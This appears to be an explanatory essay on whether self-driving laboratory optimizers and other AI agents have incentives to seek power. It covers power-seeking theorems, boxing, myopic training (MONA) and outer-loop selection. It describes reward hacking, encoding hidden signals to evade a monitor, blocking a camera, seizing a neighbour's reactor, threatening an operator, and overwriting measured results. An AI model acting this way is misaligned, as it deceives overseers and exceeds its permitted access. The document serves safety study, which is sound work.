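In the correction, the A-Lab researchers largely concede the point about novelty. The two sides' published analyses still differ widely on identification, since Leeman and colleagues judged that the vast majority of the products had been wrongly characterized. The A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, and people still have to verify its results. Dairaghi adds that the group's newer analysis software refers ambiguous X-ray patterns to a human expert.

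## Why repeated independent experiments give nothing to gain from power

A laboratory that tries five recipes for one material has five chances to record a false success, but it has the same furnaces for the fifth recipe as for the first. Likewise, whichever of the 96 conditions the flow reactor's loop runs now, it can choose among the same 96 next time, and each will give the yield it would have given before. This independence could explain why the loop would not seek a second reactor even if its horizon were long.

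A task of this kind is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player faces several machines with unknown payoffs and repeatedly chooses one. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) call these the most basic sequential problems in which the player has to balance exploring (trying machines that might pay more) against exploiting (staying with the one that has paid best). Lehéricy's lecture slides explain that in the standard version, the distribution of a machine's payoffs does not depend on the time or on earlier events.

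A Markov decision process, or MDP, is more general. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state.

| | Bandit problem | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| What an action affects | The current payoff | The next state, and through it later options and rewards |
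| Best plan if all payoffs are known | Choose the best option every time | Sometimes accept less now to reach a better state |
| Laboratory example | Running one of 96 conditions on a reactor that never changes | Spending a slot on ordering a second reactor |

Statisticians measure a bandit player's performance by regret, the payoff lost compared with choosing the best single machine every time. This standard is sensible because even a player who knew every machine's average payoff could expect to do no better. In an MDP, the same standard could be far too low, since a player who knew everything might first do something unprofitable, such as buying equipment, to earn more later.

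### A measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity called POWER, which measures how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and R(s) is its reward. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, so a γ close to 1 means a long horizon. V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward any policy can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) from this total because the agent gets that reward whatever it does. The remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³, ..., which sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns what is left into an average reward per step. E is the average over possible reward functions. In the simplest case, each state's reward is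 an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

Turner and colleagues work this out for a small graph. One state, such as being shut down, is a dead end that the agent can never leave. The agent collects the same reward there at every step, so the state's POWER is the average of one random number, 1/2. In another state, the agent can either stay for ever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. An optimal agent settles in whichever has the larger reward, so the POWER of a state with two lasting options is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3.

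A third state falls in between. The agent can stay there, but if it visits the neighbour it has to come straight back, so it can collect a neighbour's higher reward only on every other step. The POWER of this state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is close to 0, this is almost 2/3, because only the next step counts and the forced return comes after it. It falls to 0.61 when γ is 0.5, and towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

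In this framework, an action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

### The same value for all 96 conditions

Let the reactor's state be the condition it has just run, and let the reward be that condition's yield. Assume that the loop can run any condition next and can repeat any condition forever. This ignores fouled tubes and reagents running out.

Turner and colleagues prove that a state's POWER is at most the highest reward in any state, averaged over reward functions. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step, with certainty, and can stay in any state indefinitely. All 96 conditions meet this requirement. For uniform random rewards between 0 and 1, the highest of n rewards averages n/(n + 1), because n random points divide that range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one lies above the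 highest point. Every condition therefore has a POWER of 96/97, or about 0.99.

The exact figure doesn't matter, as long as it is the same for every condition. If the chemist allowed temperatures in steps of 10 °C instead of 20, there would be 176 conditions and the figure would be 176/177 for each, so no experiment would lead to more power than another.

The proof of this equality covers any distribution of bounded rewards, including one that gives all its weight to a single objective. If the objective is yield and the best condition has a true yield of 77%, every state has a POWER of 0.77. If the objective were instead the amount of toxic waste made in each run, the value would be different but still equal across the states. The equality also holds at any discount rate, so the condition the reactor has just run matters no more when the loop plans a thousand years of runs than when it plans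 one step ahead.

### When actions leave different options

Suppose the chemist can permanently install one of two solvent racks. The small rack holds one of the four solvents and allows 24 conditions, and the large rack holds the other three and allows 72. Installing a rack produces no yield. With uniform random rewards, POWER is 24/25, or 0.960, after installing the small rack and 72/73, or 0.986, after installing the large one. For three-quarters of random objectives, the best of the 96 conditions uses a solvent from the large rack, so an agent that plans beyond the installation step would choose that rack.

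Only the first decision here affects what comes later, and the rest is an ordinary bandit problem. That decision includes a power-seeking option, while a thousand runs on the full reactor include none. The number of steps therefore matters less than whether the actions leave different options available. Even when they do, the difference may not affect the choice of an agent with a short horizon. If the agent counts only the reward from the next step, both racks give zero reward and it has no reason to prefer either.

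Even when options differ in POWER, an agent with a given goal may choose the one with less. Turner and colleagues include an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. Or suppose a factory can stay idle for any length of time or commit permanently to one of four products. The idle state has five lasting options, counting idleness itself, so its POWER is 5/6. Committing to a product leaves no other options, so each product has a POWER of 1/2. But for four out of five random objectives, the best move is to commit to a product at once.

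### Knowledge does accumulate

POWER is defined for an optimal agent that already knows every reward. A real loop lacks that knowledge, and the result of one run helps in choosing the next. Suppose one condition reliably yields 62%, and an untested one yields either 40% or 80% with equal probability. If the goal is the highest total yield and one run remains, the loop should use the 62% condition, since the untested one averages only 60%. If two runs remain, it should test the unknown condition first, then repeat it if it yields 80% or switch to the familiar one if it yields 40%. The first run averages 60% and the second 71%, for an average total of 131 points, against 124 for running the familiar condition twice.

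The loop accepts a lower expected yield now for an advantage later, as it would if it were buying equipment. Tarsney treats information as a form of power. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Free information cannot narrow that range, because the agent can ignore it, so he expects most agents to share the goal of gathering information.

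By that definition, a loop that explores does seek power. But it can only learn which of its 96 conditions is best, and learning this doesn't let it run any others, so the knowledge has limited value. In the example, the knowledge adds at most nine points per run, the difference between 62 and the average of 62 and 80.

### Agents that are not optimal

An optimizer with a Gaussian process and an acquisition function is not an optimal agent, and many real problems do not fit a finite MDP. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the argument to a much wider class of decision procedures. It requires the procedure to be retargetable, meaning that rearranging its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

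The reasoning is the same as in Turner's argument about satisficers. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player can die by running into a ghost, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. If a goal makes death the best choice, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives two goals that favour survival. The argument applies to any procedure whose choices change to match such swaps, including an ordinary bandit algorithm that learns payoffs by trial and error.

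The flow reactor's loop is roughly retargetable too. If the condition it recommends exchanged yields with another, the loop would usually recommend the other instead. Since 72 of the 96 conditions use one of three solvents, most rearrangements of the yields would lead the loop to recommend a condition that uses one of those three. But this tendency has nothing to do with power, because running a condition in one of those solvents leaves the loop with no more options than running one in the fourth.

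Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning, and less useful, than retargetability over final outcomes. In another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five controls: up, down, left, right and jump. If the goal assigns a reward to each control, then for most such goals the best control is one of the four other than "down". But if the goal assigns rewards to what the player can reach later, and every control except "down" leads to death, then "down" is best for most goals because it leaves the rest of the game open.

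They also argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. DQN, an early algorithm, never got out of the game's first room, so changing its reward could not have sent it to another. Algorithms that explore better can reach more rooms, so changing the reward can redirect them to more places. But a better optimizer on the flow reactor would only find the best of the same 96 conditions more reliably.

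### An agent that can only write text

In an online debate with Turner, a critic described a related case in which a chatbot sells things to customers. At each turn the chatbot can send any message, and the state is all the text written so far. Each message therefore leads to a different state, and all these states have the same number of possible continuations. If the chatbot can keep writing even after the customer has closed the browser window, nothing reduces its later options. When the rewards for the states are random and independent, every state has the same POWER.

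Turner agreed, and concluded that most goals would not favour a takeover in this setting. Events in the world cannot change which messages the agent can choose from, so it is in effect filling a row of numbered boxes with text. If one goal favours a particular message, a rearranged goal will favour a different message just as strongly.

The critic replied that the chatbot's goal was not random. Suppose the goal is to maximize the customer's total payments, and one message would trick the customer into starting a process that takes over computers worldwide and records enormous payments. The best policy would then send that message, or another that brings in at least as much. Turner answered that the same is trivially true of any message, and that instrumental convergence concerns what is best for most goals, not for one goal.

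The critic also argued that the theory's results depend on how it describes states. One example adds a log of every action the agent chooses to a setting in which most goals favour survival. If the log keeps working even after the agent has lost all influence over the rest of the world, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and POWER is again equal throughout. It would be strange if adding a log removed the danger. Turner replied that the log also changes the set of possible goals. Most goals over the enlarged states depend on the log's contents, but the goals people care about usually ignore them. For those goals, the original tendency to favour survival remains.

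The reactor has a simple version of this problem. Suppose one setting would permanently break the reactor if used in the first of its 20 runs. The software could still send settings to the broken reactor, and there would be about 4.6 × 10³⁷ possible sequences for the other 19 runs, as many as if it worked. Most goals about sequences of settings therefore give no reason to protect the reactor, but a goal about yield does, because a broken reactor produces nothing.

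Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that a designer cannot get any desired answer just by describing the states differently. Most goals would favour death in Pac-Man if the agent distinguished 5 googolplex versions of being caught by the ghost, but the agent does not in fact represent the game that way. Whether the flow reactor's conditions stay available likewise depends on the pumps, the bottles and the tube, even if the software treats the reactor as a bandit problem.

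Turner seems right about what the theorems predict. But the critic's question matters more for a laboratory, because someone has already chosen the objective. Equal POWER means that no output gives the agent a better position from which to choose later outputs, but the best output for the chosen objective could still be harmful.

### A single choice among programs

Suppose the loop outputs a program that controls the laboratory for an hour, rather than outputting a solvent, a temperature and an amount of catalyst. After each hour a technician wipes the computer and restores the equipment, so no program affects later choices or payoffs. This is still a bandit problem, and no program has more POWER than another.

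A program can nevertheless acquire resources and use them within its own hour. If each reactor run takes ten minutes, a program that uses only its own reactor completes six runs. Another program spends the first ten minutes taking control of an idle reactor next door over the laboratory network, while its own reactor keeps working, and completes 11. If yields again scatter around 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of six averages about 59% and the best of 11 about 64%. A loop that scores programs by the best yield within the hour will therefore score the second higher on average, even though it optimizes only the current choice. The loop would first have to find such a program, which a random search would almost never do. The technician can return the reactor afterwards, but may not be able to undo what the program did to the neighbours' work.

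Choosing among temperatures is much safer than choosing among programs, because a single chosen program can make many decisions in sequence, while a temperature setting can make none. On the flow reactor, a one-run horizon prevents planned purchases only because their benefit would come after the run. It does not prevent them when one action, such as running a program, can include both the purchase and the benefit.

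Turner's *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes an AI that is in one half of a universe and can never affect the other half, where people live. Even if its goal were badly wrong, it would have no reason to seek power over them. A commenter replied that the AI might still protect itself and gather resources in its own half. The flow reactor's fixed settings separate the software from the rest of the building in a similar but weaker way. A program with network access can cross this separation, even if each program is chosen independently of the last.

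### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that the theorems support much of what people have concluded from them. One of his objections is that they concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the feared outcome is that AI systems take enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons will accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent could also use POWER for almost anything, including, in Thorstad's example, saving whales. The same gap exists in the laboratory, because the theorems do not establish that a second reactor counts as power. Someone has to work out which options it would add, as with the solvent racks.

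Thorstad also proposes a simple fix for the threat, which is to replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. If the theorems' defenders accept this, they have an easy way to make agents harmless. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then they could no longer rely on the number of states, as they did when arguing that agents avoid shutdown.

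The idealized reactor has the same structure as Dreamland, since the loop can move between any two of its 96 conditions in one step. Thorstad's objection does not affect the result that all 96 conditions have equal POWER, because that result holds for each objective separately and does not depend on what most objectives favour. The objection does weaken the conclusion about the racks, because if the three solvents in the large rack behave almost identically, they are effectively one solvent and the large rack loses most of its advantage.

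Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearranged versions of it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but does not make him much more likely to commit one. His earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), similarly argues that what matters is how agents will behave given the choices their designers make, not how they would behave if nobody exercised any judgement.

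Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. Thorstad's point is convincing for a laboratory with a written objective. If the small rack contains the best solvent, an agent that knows this and maximizes yield will install the small rack, even if most other objectives would favour another.

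None of this shows that agents will not seek power. Thorstad argues that the theorems give too little support for the claim that agents will seek power, not that the claim is false. Agents may also seek power when a theorem's conditions fail, because the conditions Turner and colleagues give are sufficient for a tendency to seek power, but not necessary. Many of their results require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, and they note that irregular randomness can make this hard to satisfy.

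Suppose a valve in the large rack sticks once in a thousand runs and delivers the wrong solvent. The large rack may then no longer contain an exact copy of the small rack's options, in which case the theorem does not apply. But the large rack still offers almost everything it did before, and most random objectives would still favour it. The failed condition therefore does not prove that the agent has no reason to prefer the large rack. Likewise, if some reactor conditions become unavailable after certain runs, the proposition gives only a maximum for each state's POWER, and an engineer has to calculate whether the states still have equal values.

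## Laboratory loops that plan ahead, and short horizons that do not stay short

A real flow reactor changes as it runs. Tubes clog, catalysts lose activity, reagents run out and traces of one mixture contaminate the next. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Microfluidics for Drug Delivery Applications* lists fouling, pressure drift and reagent degradation among the reasons the best way to operate a small flow system can change over time. Once one run affects what later runs can do, the task is no longer a bandit problem, and planning ahead becomes useful.

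Suppose one of the reactor's four solvents leaves a deposit in the tube, so that once the reactor has run any of the 24 conditions using that solvent, it can run only those 24. While the tube is clean, every condition is one step away, and POWER, which measures how well an optimal agent could do on average over many goals, is 96/97, or about 0.990. Once the tube is fouled, POWER is 24/25, or 0.960, the same as with the small solvent rack. Again, there is a 75% chance that the best condition for a random objective uses one of the other three solvents, and an optimal planner with such an objective would never foul the tube. But here the options are lost through an ordinary experiment rather than an obvious commitment like installing a rack.

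The yields in a real loop aren't known in advance, so the fouling solvent may be worth trying. In the first example of expected improvement, the best yield so far is 62%, and conditions A and B have expected improvements of 3.07 and 1.40 points. Suppose A uses the fouling solvent and B uses another, with two runs left and nothing else worth testing. A loop that considers one run at a time chooses A, and B can no longer be tested. A loop that plans both runs does B first and then A, for an expected total improvement of about 4.0 points.

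The planner still fouls the tube, but it waits until the last run, when it no longer needs a clean one, and leaves the deposit for the next user. Planning ahead leads the loop to keep conditions available for later runs, but only within its own campaign, and it can keep at most the 96 it started with.

### Planning over future knowledge

Standard Bayesian optimization assumes that any experiment can follow any other. *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (Folch, Shafei and colleagues, 2024) extends it to cases where each experiment limits which ones can come next. Its main application is a flow reactor that keeps measuring while its settings change slowly, so the software cannot jump between distant conditions. In the benchmark, the software made ten passes of ten measurements each. Within a pass, the time the mixture spent in the reactor could not decrease,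 because speeding up the flow can spoil the readings. If the software moved to long times too early, it could not test shorter ones until the next pass. The algorithm that planned ahead did better than the others, including one that chose each step greedily.

Another reason to plan is that each result will improve later choices. Lookahead Bayesian optimization takes this into account. *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* (2019) treats it as a sequential decision process whose state is the set of results collected so far. If D is that set and k runs remain, the value of running condition x is

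v_k(x | D) = EI(x | D) + E_y[max over x′ of v_(k−1)(x′ | D plus the result y at x)]

The first term is the expected improvement from this run. The second is the value of the best plan for the remaining runs once this run's result y is added to the data, averaged over the possible values of y. With one run left, only the first term remains. *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (2020) uses the best yield observed by the end of the last run as the final score, which is what the improvements add up to.

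The calculation grows quickly with the number of runs planned. If the software distinguishes only ten levels of yield, a plan for three runs of the flow reactor has 96 × 10 × 96 × 10 × 96 branches, or about 88 million. According to *Nonmyopic Gaussian Process Optimization with Macro-Actions* (2020), earlier methods were practical for at most five observations ahead. Folch and colleagues put the usual figure below three. Their method plans over more than a hundred steps by scoring a plan only on which conditions it visits, not on their order or on every possible result. Even a short lookahead can help. In *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024), algorithms that planned three or four steps ahead outperformed a one-step method at tuning the controller of a simulated reactor.

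If experiments leave the reactor unchanged, one experiment can help a later one only by providing information. Gathering information is then the only instrumental goal of a loop that plans ahead. If the reactor can foul, the loop also has an instrumental goal of keeping conditions available for later experiments.

A limited budget adds a version of the second aim. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (2021) gives no credit for results that arrive after the money has run out, so cheap experiments gain value by leaving money for others. The loop may save money, but none of its experiments can bring any in. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a general rule for self-driving laboratories that adds a bonus for information to the expected result and subtracts cost and risk. The rule is still limited to experiments that the instruments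 and protocols allow.

### AlphaFlow

Some chemistry takes many steps, and the value of a step may appear only several steps later. Reinforcement learning suits such problems because the software learns from rewards which actions lead to good results over a sequence. In an early laboratory example, Volk, Epps and colleagues (2023) built AlphaFlow to grow a shell of cadmium sulfide around quantum dots, nanocrystals whose colour depends on their size.

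The reaction took place in a 10-microlitre droplet. At each step, the software injected one of four liquids: a stabilizer called oleylamine, a source of sulfur, a source of cadmium, or formamide, which washes the dots. With up to 20 injections, there were more than 10¹² possible sequences. The software represented the droplet's state by the last four injections. The reward came from the droplet's spectrum, which showed how much the shell had grown, how uniform the dots were and how brightly they glowed.

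To choose an injection, the software simulated sequences four injections ahead. One model predicted the reward at each step, and another predicted the chance that the droplet would still be usable. The second model mattered because 45% of the possible sequences for the first three injections ruined the droplet. The software multiplied the predicted rewards by the chances that the droplet would still be usable and added a bonus for uncertain options, as an upper confidence bound does.

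After 920 injections, AlphaFlow settled on a repeating cycle of five injections, two fewer than the conventional recipe. Over six cycles, the absorption peak moved 26 nanometres further than with the conventional recipe, a sign of a thicker shell, and the dots glowed 450% more brightly. Part of this advantage depended on starting with dots that had been diluted weeks earlier. With freshly diluted dots, shell growth did not stall under either recipe, although AlphaFlow's dots were still brighter. In a second campaign, the software varied the volume and timing of each injection, and by the fourth cycle it had improved the measure of uniformity by another 40%.

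These results depended on planning. The amount of oleylamine in the first injection barely affected the immediate reward, but it could determine whether the droplet failed two or three injections later. In some steps of the second campaign, the software accepted less uniform dots to get more uniform ones later. A loop with a one-step horizon would not have accounted for these later effects.

Planning also made the reward harder to design. A simple weighted sum of the three measurements could reward skipping the washes, which moved the absorption peak quickly but damaged the dots. Volk and colleagues therefore rewarded the rate of improvement. But early steps that made the droplet worse could raise the reward for later steps, because the recovery counted as improvement. They changed the formula again so that only real gains counted.

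AlphaFlow had a longer horizon, but its actions were still restricted. It learned to choose actions for their effect on later steps, but all it could do was inject one of four liquids into a droplet. It could run for over 1,000 hours because a valve refilled its syringes from larger bottles, but this happened automatically and was not an action the software could choose. If the syringes could run dry and "refill" had been a fifth action, a planner that tracked their contents could have learned to refill them, because later injections depended on it. That would have been harmless resource acquisition, limited to what people had put in the bottles.

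More recent systems also act only through the settings of a fixed process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Self-Optimization of Flow Chemistry* trains an agent on a mathematical model of a tubular reactor that makes imines, a class of organic compound, and then tests the agent's chosen conditions in an experiment. *Data-driven microstructural optimization of Ag-Bi-I perovskite-inspired materials* applies reinforcement learning to the successive steps of making a light-absorbing film. That agent learned from 27 of 1,728 possible combinations and explored the rest in about three and a half minutes of computing. The review of microfluidics describes agents that adjust pumps to compensate for small clogs.

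### A sealed room and a deadline

AlphaFlow's plans could affect only the droplet because its actions were limited to four liquids. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, asked how to confine an agent that can write text to a person. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), works in episodes of many steps and maximizes only the reward for the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages, types replies and enters the rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

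BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the rewards for the episode are fixed. Gaining money or computers outside would therefore come too late to increase those rewards. In a causal influence diagram, no path runs from the agent's actions through the outside world to the current episode's rewards.

This depends on both a laboratory agent's available actions and its time horizon. If the agent could send messages to a chemist or write code, there would be four possible arrangements.

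| | Score stops when the door opens | Score includes later results |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratory | Nothing outside can raise the score | Persuading the chemist to buy a reactor can pay |
| Laboratory on a network | Taking over the reactor next door can pay | Both can pay |

The hour-long programs discussed earlier, which could use a neighbour's reactor before the technician's reset, belong in the lower left of this table.

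Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI could still seek power inside the room. It might threaten harm outside the room to make the operator enter high rewards. They reply that BoMAI could carry out a threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving. They add that the agent would have no reason to prefer a catastrophic threat to a more believable one. Doing nothing works if the operator recognizes the threat and stays calm, but the agent might also get the operator to help unknowingly.

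BoMAI provably earns, eventually, at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. But the algorithm needs far too much computation to run, and the safety result holds only in the long run and only if the agent comes to believe that outside events cannot affect its reward.

A working laboratory would be hard to seal for a whole campaign because reagents must come in and waste must go out. For the ordinary flow reactor, the limit of 96 settings already provides much of the containment that walls would. The software would need a sealed room only if its outputs became much less restricted.

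### One step at a time, with approval

A one-step horizon removes long plans, including useful ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the useful plans without letting the agent discover long plans of its own, using a method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate and later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement, made when the agent acts, of how useful the action will be.

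Suppose the flow reactor's software has the 97th option, ordering a second reactor, which a one-run loop has no reason to do. If the chemist thinks the order is worth four points over the week, MONA would add four points to the order's score. The order would then beat condition A, which has an expected improvement of 3.07, and the software would place it. The chemist would presumably not approve an option that took over the neighbours' reactor, and the software would gain nothing from it in the current run. MONA therefore permits resource acquisition when a person understands its purpose and approves it.

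Farquhar and colleagues use the path test for instrumental control incentives to show that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent could therefore still gain by misleading the chemist about the order it is proposing, but not by preparing to mislead the chemist next week.

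The MONA paper tests its method in three settings where an agent could gain from a bad plan of two or more steps. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An overseer checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding step easy. It scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. Each method had ten training runs.

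The second setting was a simulated loan office. The model summarized each application, then decided from the summary alone, and a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

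The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice. With a one-step horizon and good approval, it pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

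The method can fail when approval is based on later outcomes. In the loan-office experiment, the researchers also based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model completed the task. The model was still trained myopically on the first step, but it learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Similarly, if the chemist set the approval for each option to the final yield in a simulation of the whole week, the flow reactor's loop would again plan over the week, whatever its nominal horizon.

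MONA also does not prevent a harmful plan that fits inside one step, such as an hour-long program. A longer horizon is not always worse or more effective. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 points and an agent that considers two loses 91, because the better start happens to lead to the better ending. A myopic agent can also, by similar luck, carry out the first half of a bad plan and then find the second half rewarding. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such plans, which seems right as long as such accidents are rare.

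MONA can also reduce performance, since an overseer may not approve a brilliant move that nobody understands. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems that existed then. They list restricting the agent's actions as an alternative that works for low-risk tasks but not for general-purpose AI. The flow reactor is restricted in this way to 96 settings, which is one reason its designers have never needed anything like MONA.

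### How an outer loop can restore an incentive

BoMAI and MONA both assume that the horizon the designers choose is the one that shapes behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this assumption can fail when a second process selects among the learners. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise performance, and revealed if the learner would actually learn that behaviour. Making a learner myopic keeps long-term incentives from being revealed, but they are still present.

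Their simplest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

In any round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −½ per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. A learner that counts only the current reward should defect, and such learners did so in the experiments.

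The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners at once, and at regular intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes the copies' settings. The researchers did not change the reward, and each learner still counted only its current reward. But with large populations and short intervals, cooperation often took over, because learners that happened to cooperate collected more reward and left more copies.

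Cooperation appeared even when selection used the reward from only one round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its current reward is likely to be 0, compared with −½ for a steady defector. With a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to increase their summed rewards, cooperation appeared only if the sum covered more than one round.

A similar correlation can mislead a myopic learner that has no outer loop. From a special starting point, a simple Q-learning program that explored a tenth of the time came to cooperate in most rounds in 10 of 30 runs. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect. The same effect could happen in a laboratory. Suppose an additive lowers the yield of the current run by two points but cleans the tube, which raises the next yield by five. If the software alternates between long stretches with and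 without the additive, yields will be three points higher in the stretches with it. The software will then learn to use the additive, even though its one-run horizon gives it no reason to.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could improve its accuracy either by predicting clicks better or by changing its users. With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy improved sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so tests on less accurate recommenders may not reveal it.

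### Selecting software across campaigns

Applying this to laboratories is an analogy, because Krueger and colleagues did not study them. But laboratories do have outer loops. Chemists compare optimizers, adjust the length scale or the acquisition function after a disappointing campaign, and keep the version that worked. They are selecting software by its results over whole campaigns, even if each version optimizes only within a single run.

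Suppose a group tries several versions of the flow-reactor software, all with the 97th option. Because of an odd starting assumption, one version predicts a very high yield for the reactor order and places it in the first slot of every week. The record of zero yield comes too late to stop the order, and the group resets the software before each new reaction. With two reactors, this version completes 20 runs a week instead of 12. If yields scatter independently, as in the earlier estimates, its best yield in a given week has a 62.5% chance (20 in 32) of beating an ordinary version's. After 20 weeks on different reactions, its average weekly best has about a 92% chance of being higher. A group that keeps the version with the highest average will probably keep the one that buys reactors, unless it also counts their cost.

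No version in this example plans a purchase. The group's selection among versions has the same effect as a long planning horizon, but someone who inspected the acquisition function would still find that it covers only one run.

Such selection is probably weak in practice. A laboratory may run a few dozen campaigns a year, whereas Krueger and colleagues selected repeatedly among populations of up to 1,000 learners. They also note that Bayesian optimization gives an outer loop less control than population-based training. Bayesian optimization usually tunes only general settings such as the learning rate, while population-based training copies everything a successful learner has learned. A chemist who adjusts a length scale has even less control.

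Simulation could remove much of that limit. Researchers already compare optimizers on stored data, as Hickman and colleagues did, and reinforcement learning for flow chemistry often begins with training on a mathematical model. If the simulated laboratory included fouling, orders and deliveries, thousands of simulated campaigns could select for behavior that no single run rewards.

Selection can only favour habits that the available actions allow. With only the original 96 settings, it might favour versions that leave the fouling solvent until last, but it could not produce one that orders a reactor. The exception is equipment gained through people. If a department keeps the software whose results attract the most funding, it may end up with software that produces striking results, whether or not they are correct. New equipment would then affect which software survives, rather than being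 just a side effect of the loop's choices.

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investments benefit others. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though with ten learners and the shortest interval cooperation sometimes remained as high as 20%. It did not work for the news recommender, where the copies diverged and came to need different behaviour. A laboratory that selects software on weekly results would have to move each version to a different reactor after each of the 12 slots, and by the researchers' rule it would need at least 13 similar reactors. Charging each version for the equipment it orders would cost the laboratory much less, but it would correct only the investments that someone had thought to charge for.

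## What a surrogate model cannot represent

Software with a limited model cannot plan to buy a reactor if nothing in it predicts what a reactor does. Selection across campaigns can still favour software that buys reactors without such a prediction.

Planning to buy a reactor requires predicting that the order will bring a reactor, that the reactor will allow more runs, and that more runs will raise the best yield. The flow reactor's Gaussian process can't predict any of these steps. It has no variable for money, suppliers or the chemist, so the loop can't make plans that involve them, even with a long horizon and a lot to gain. It also has no variable for the computer it runs on or for the software itself, so it can't predict that being switched off would lower the yield.

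### Planning compared with trial and error

We can see how much the limited model contributes by keeping the Gaussian process and widening the action space. Suppose the software can also send any of 100 commands to the laboratory's network, each taking up one of the week's 12 slots. The programmer encodes the commands as extra conditions, unrelated to one another. Ninety-nine do nothing and return a yield of zero, but one writes 100 into the database in place of the detector's reading.

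The model starts with the same default prediction for every command, so the loop will begin trying commands once it has run out of more promising chemistry, as with the order for a second reactor. On average, it will reach the command that alters the database after about 50 attempts, or four weeks, and will then report that command as the best condition it has found. A planner with a model of the database could have sent the command in the first slot, but the Gaussian process can find it by trial and error without such a model.

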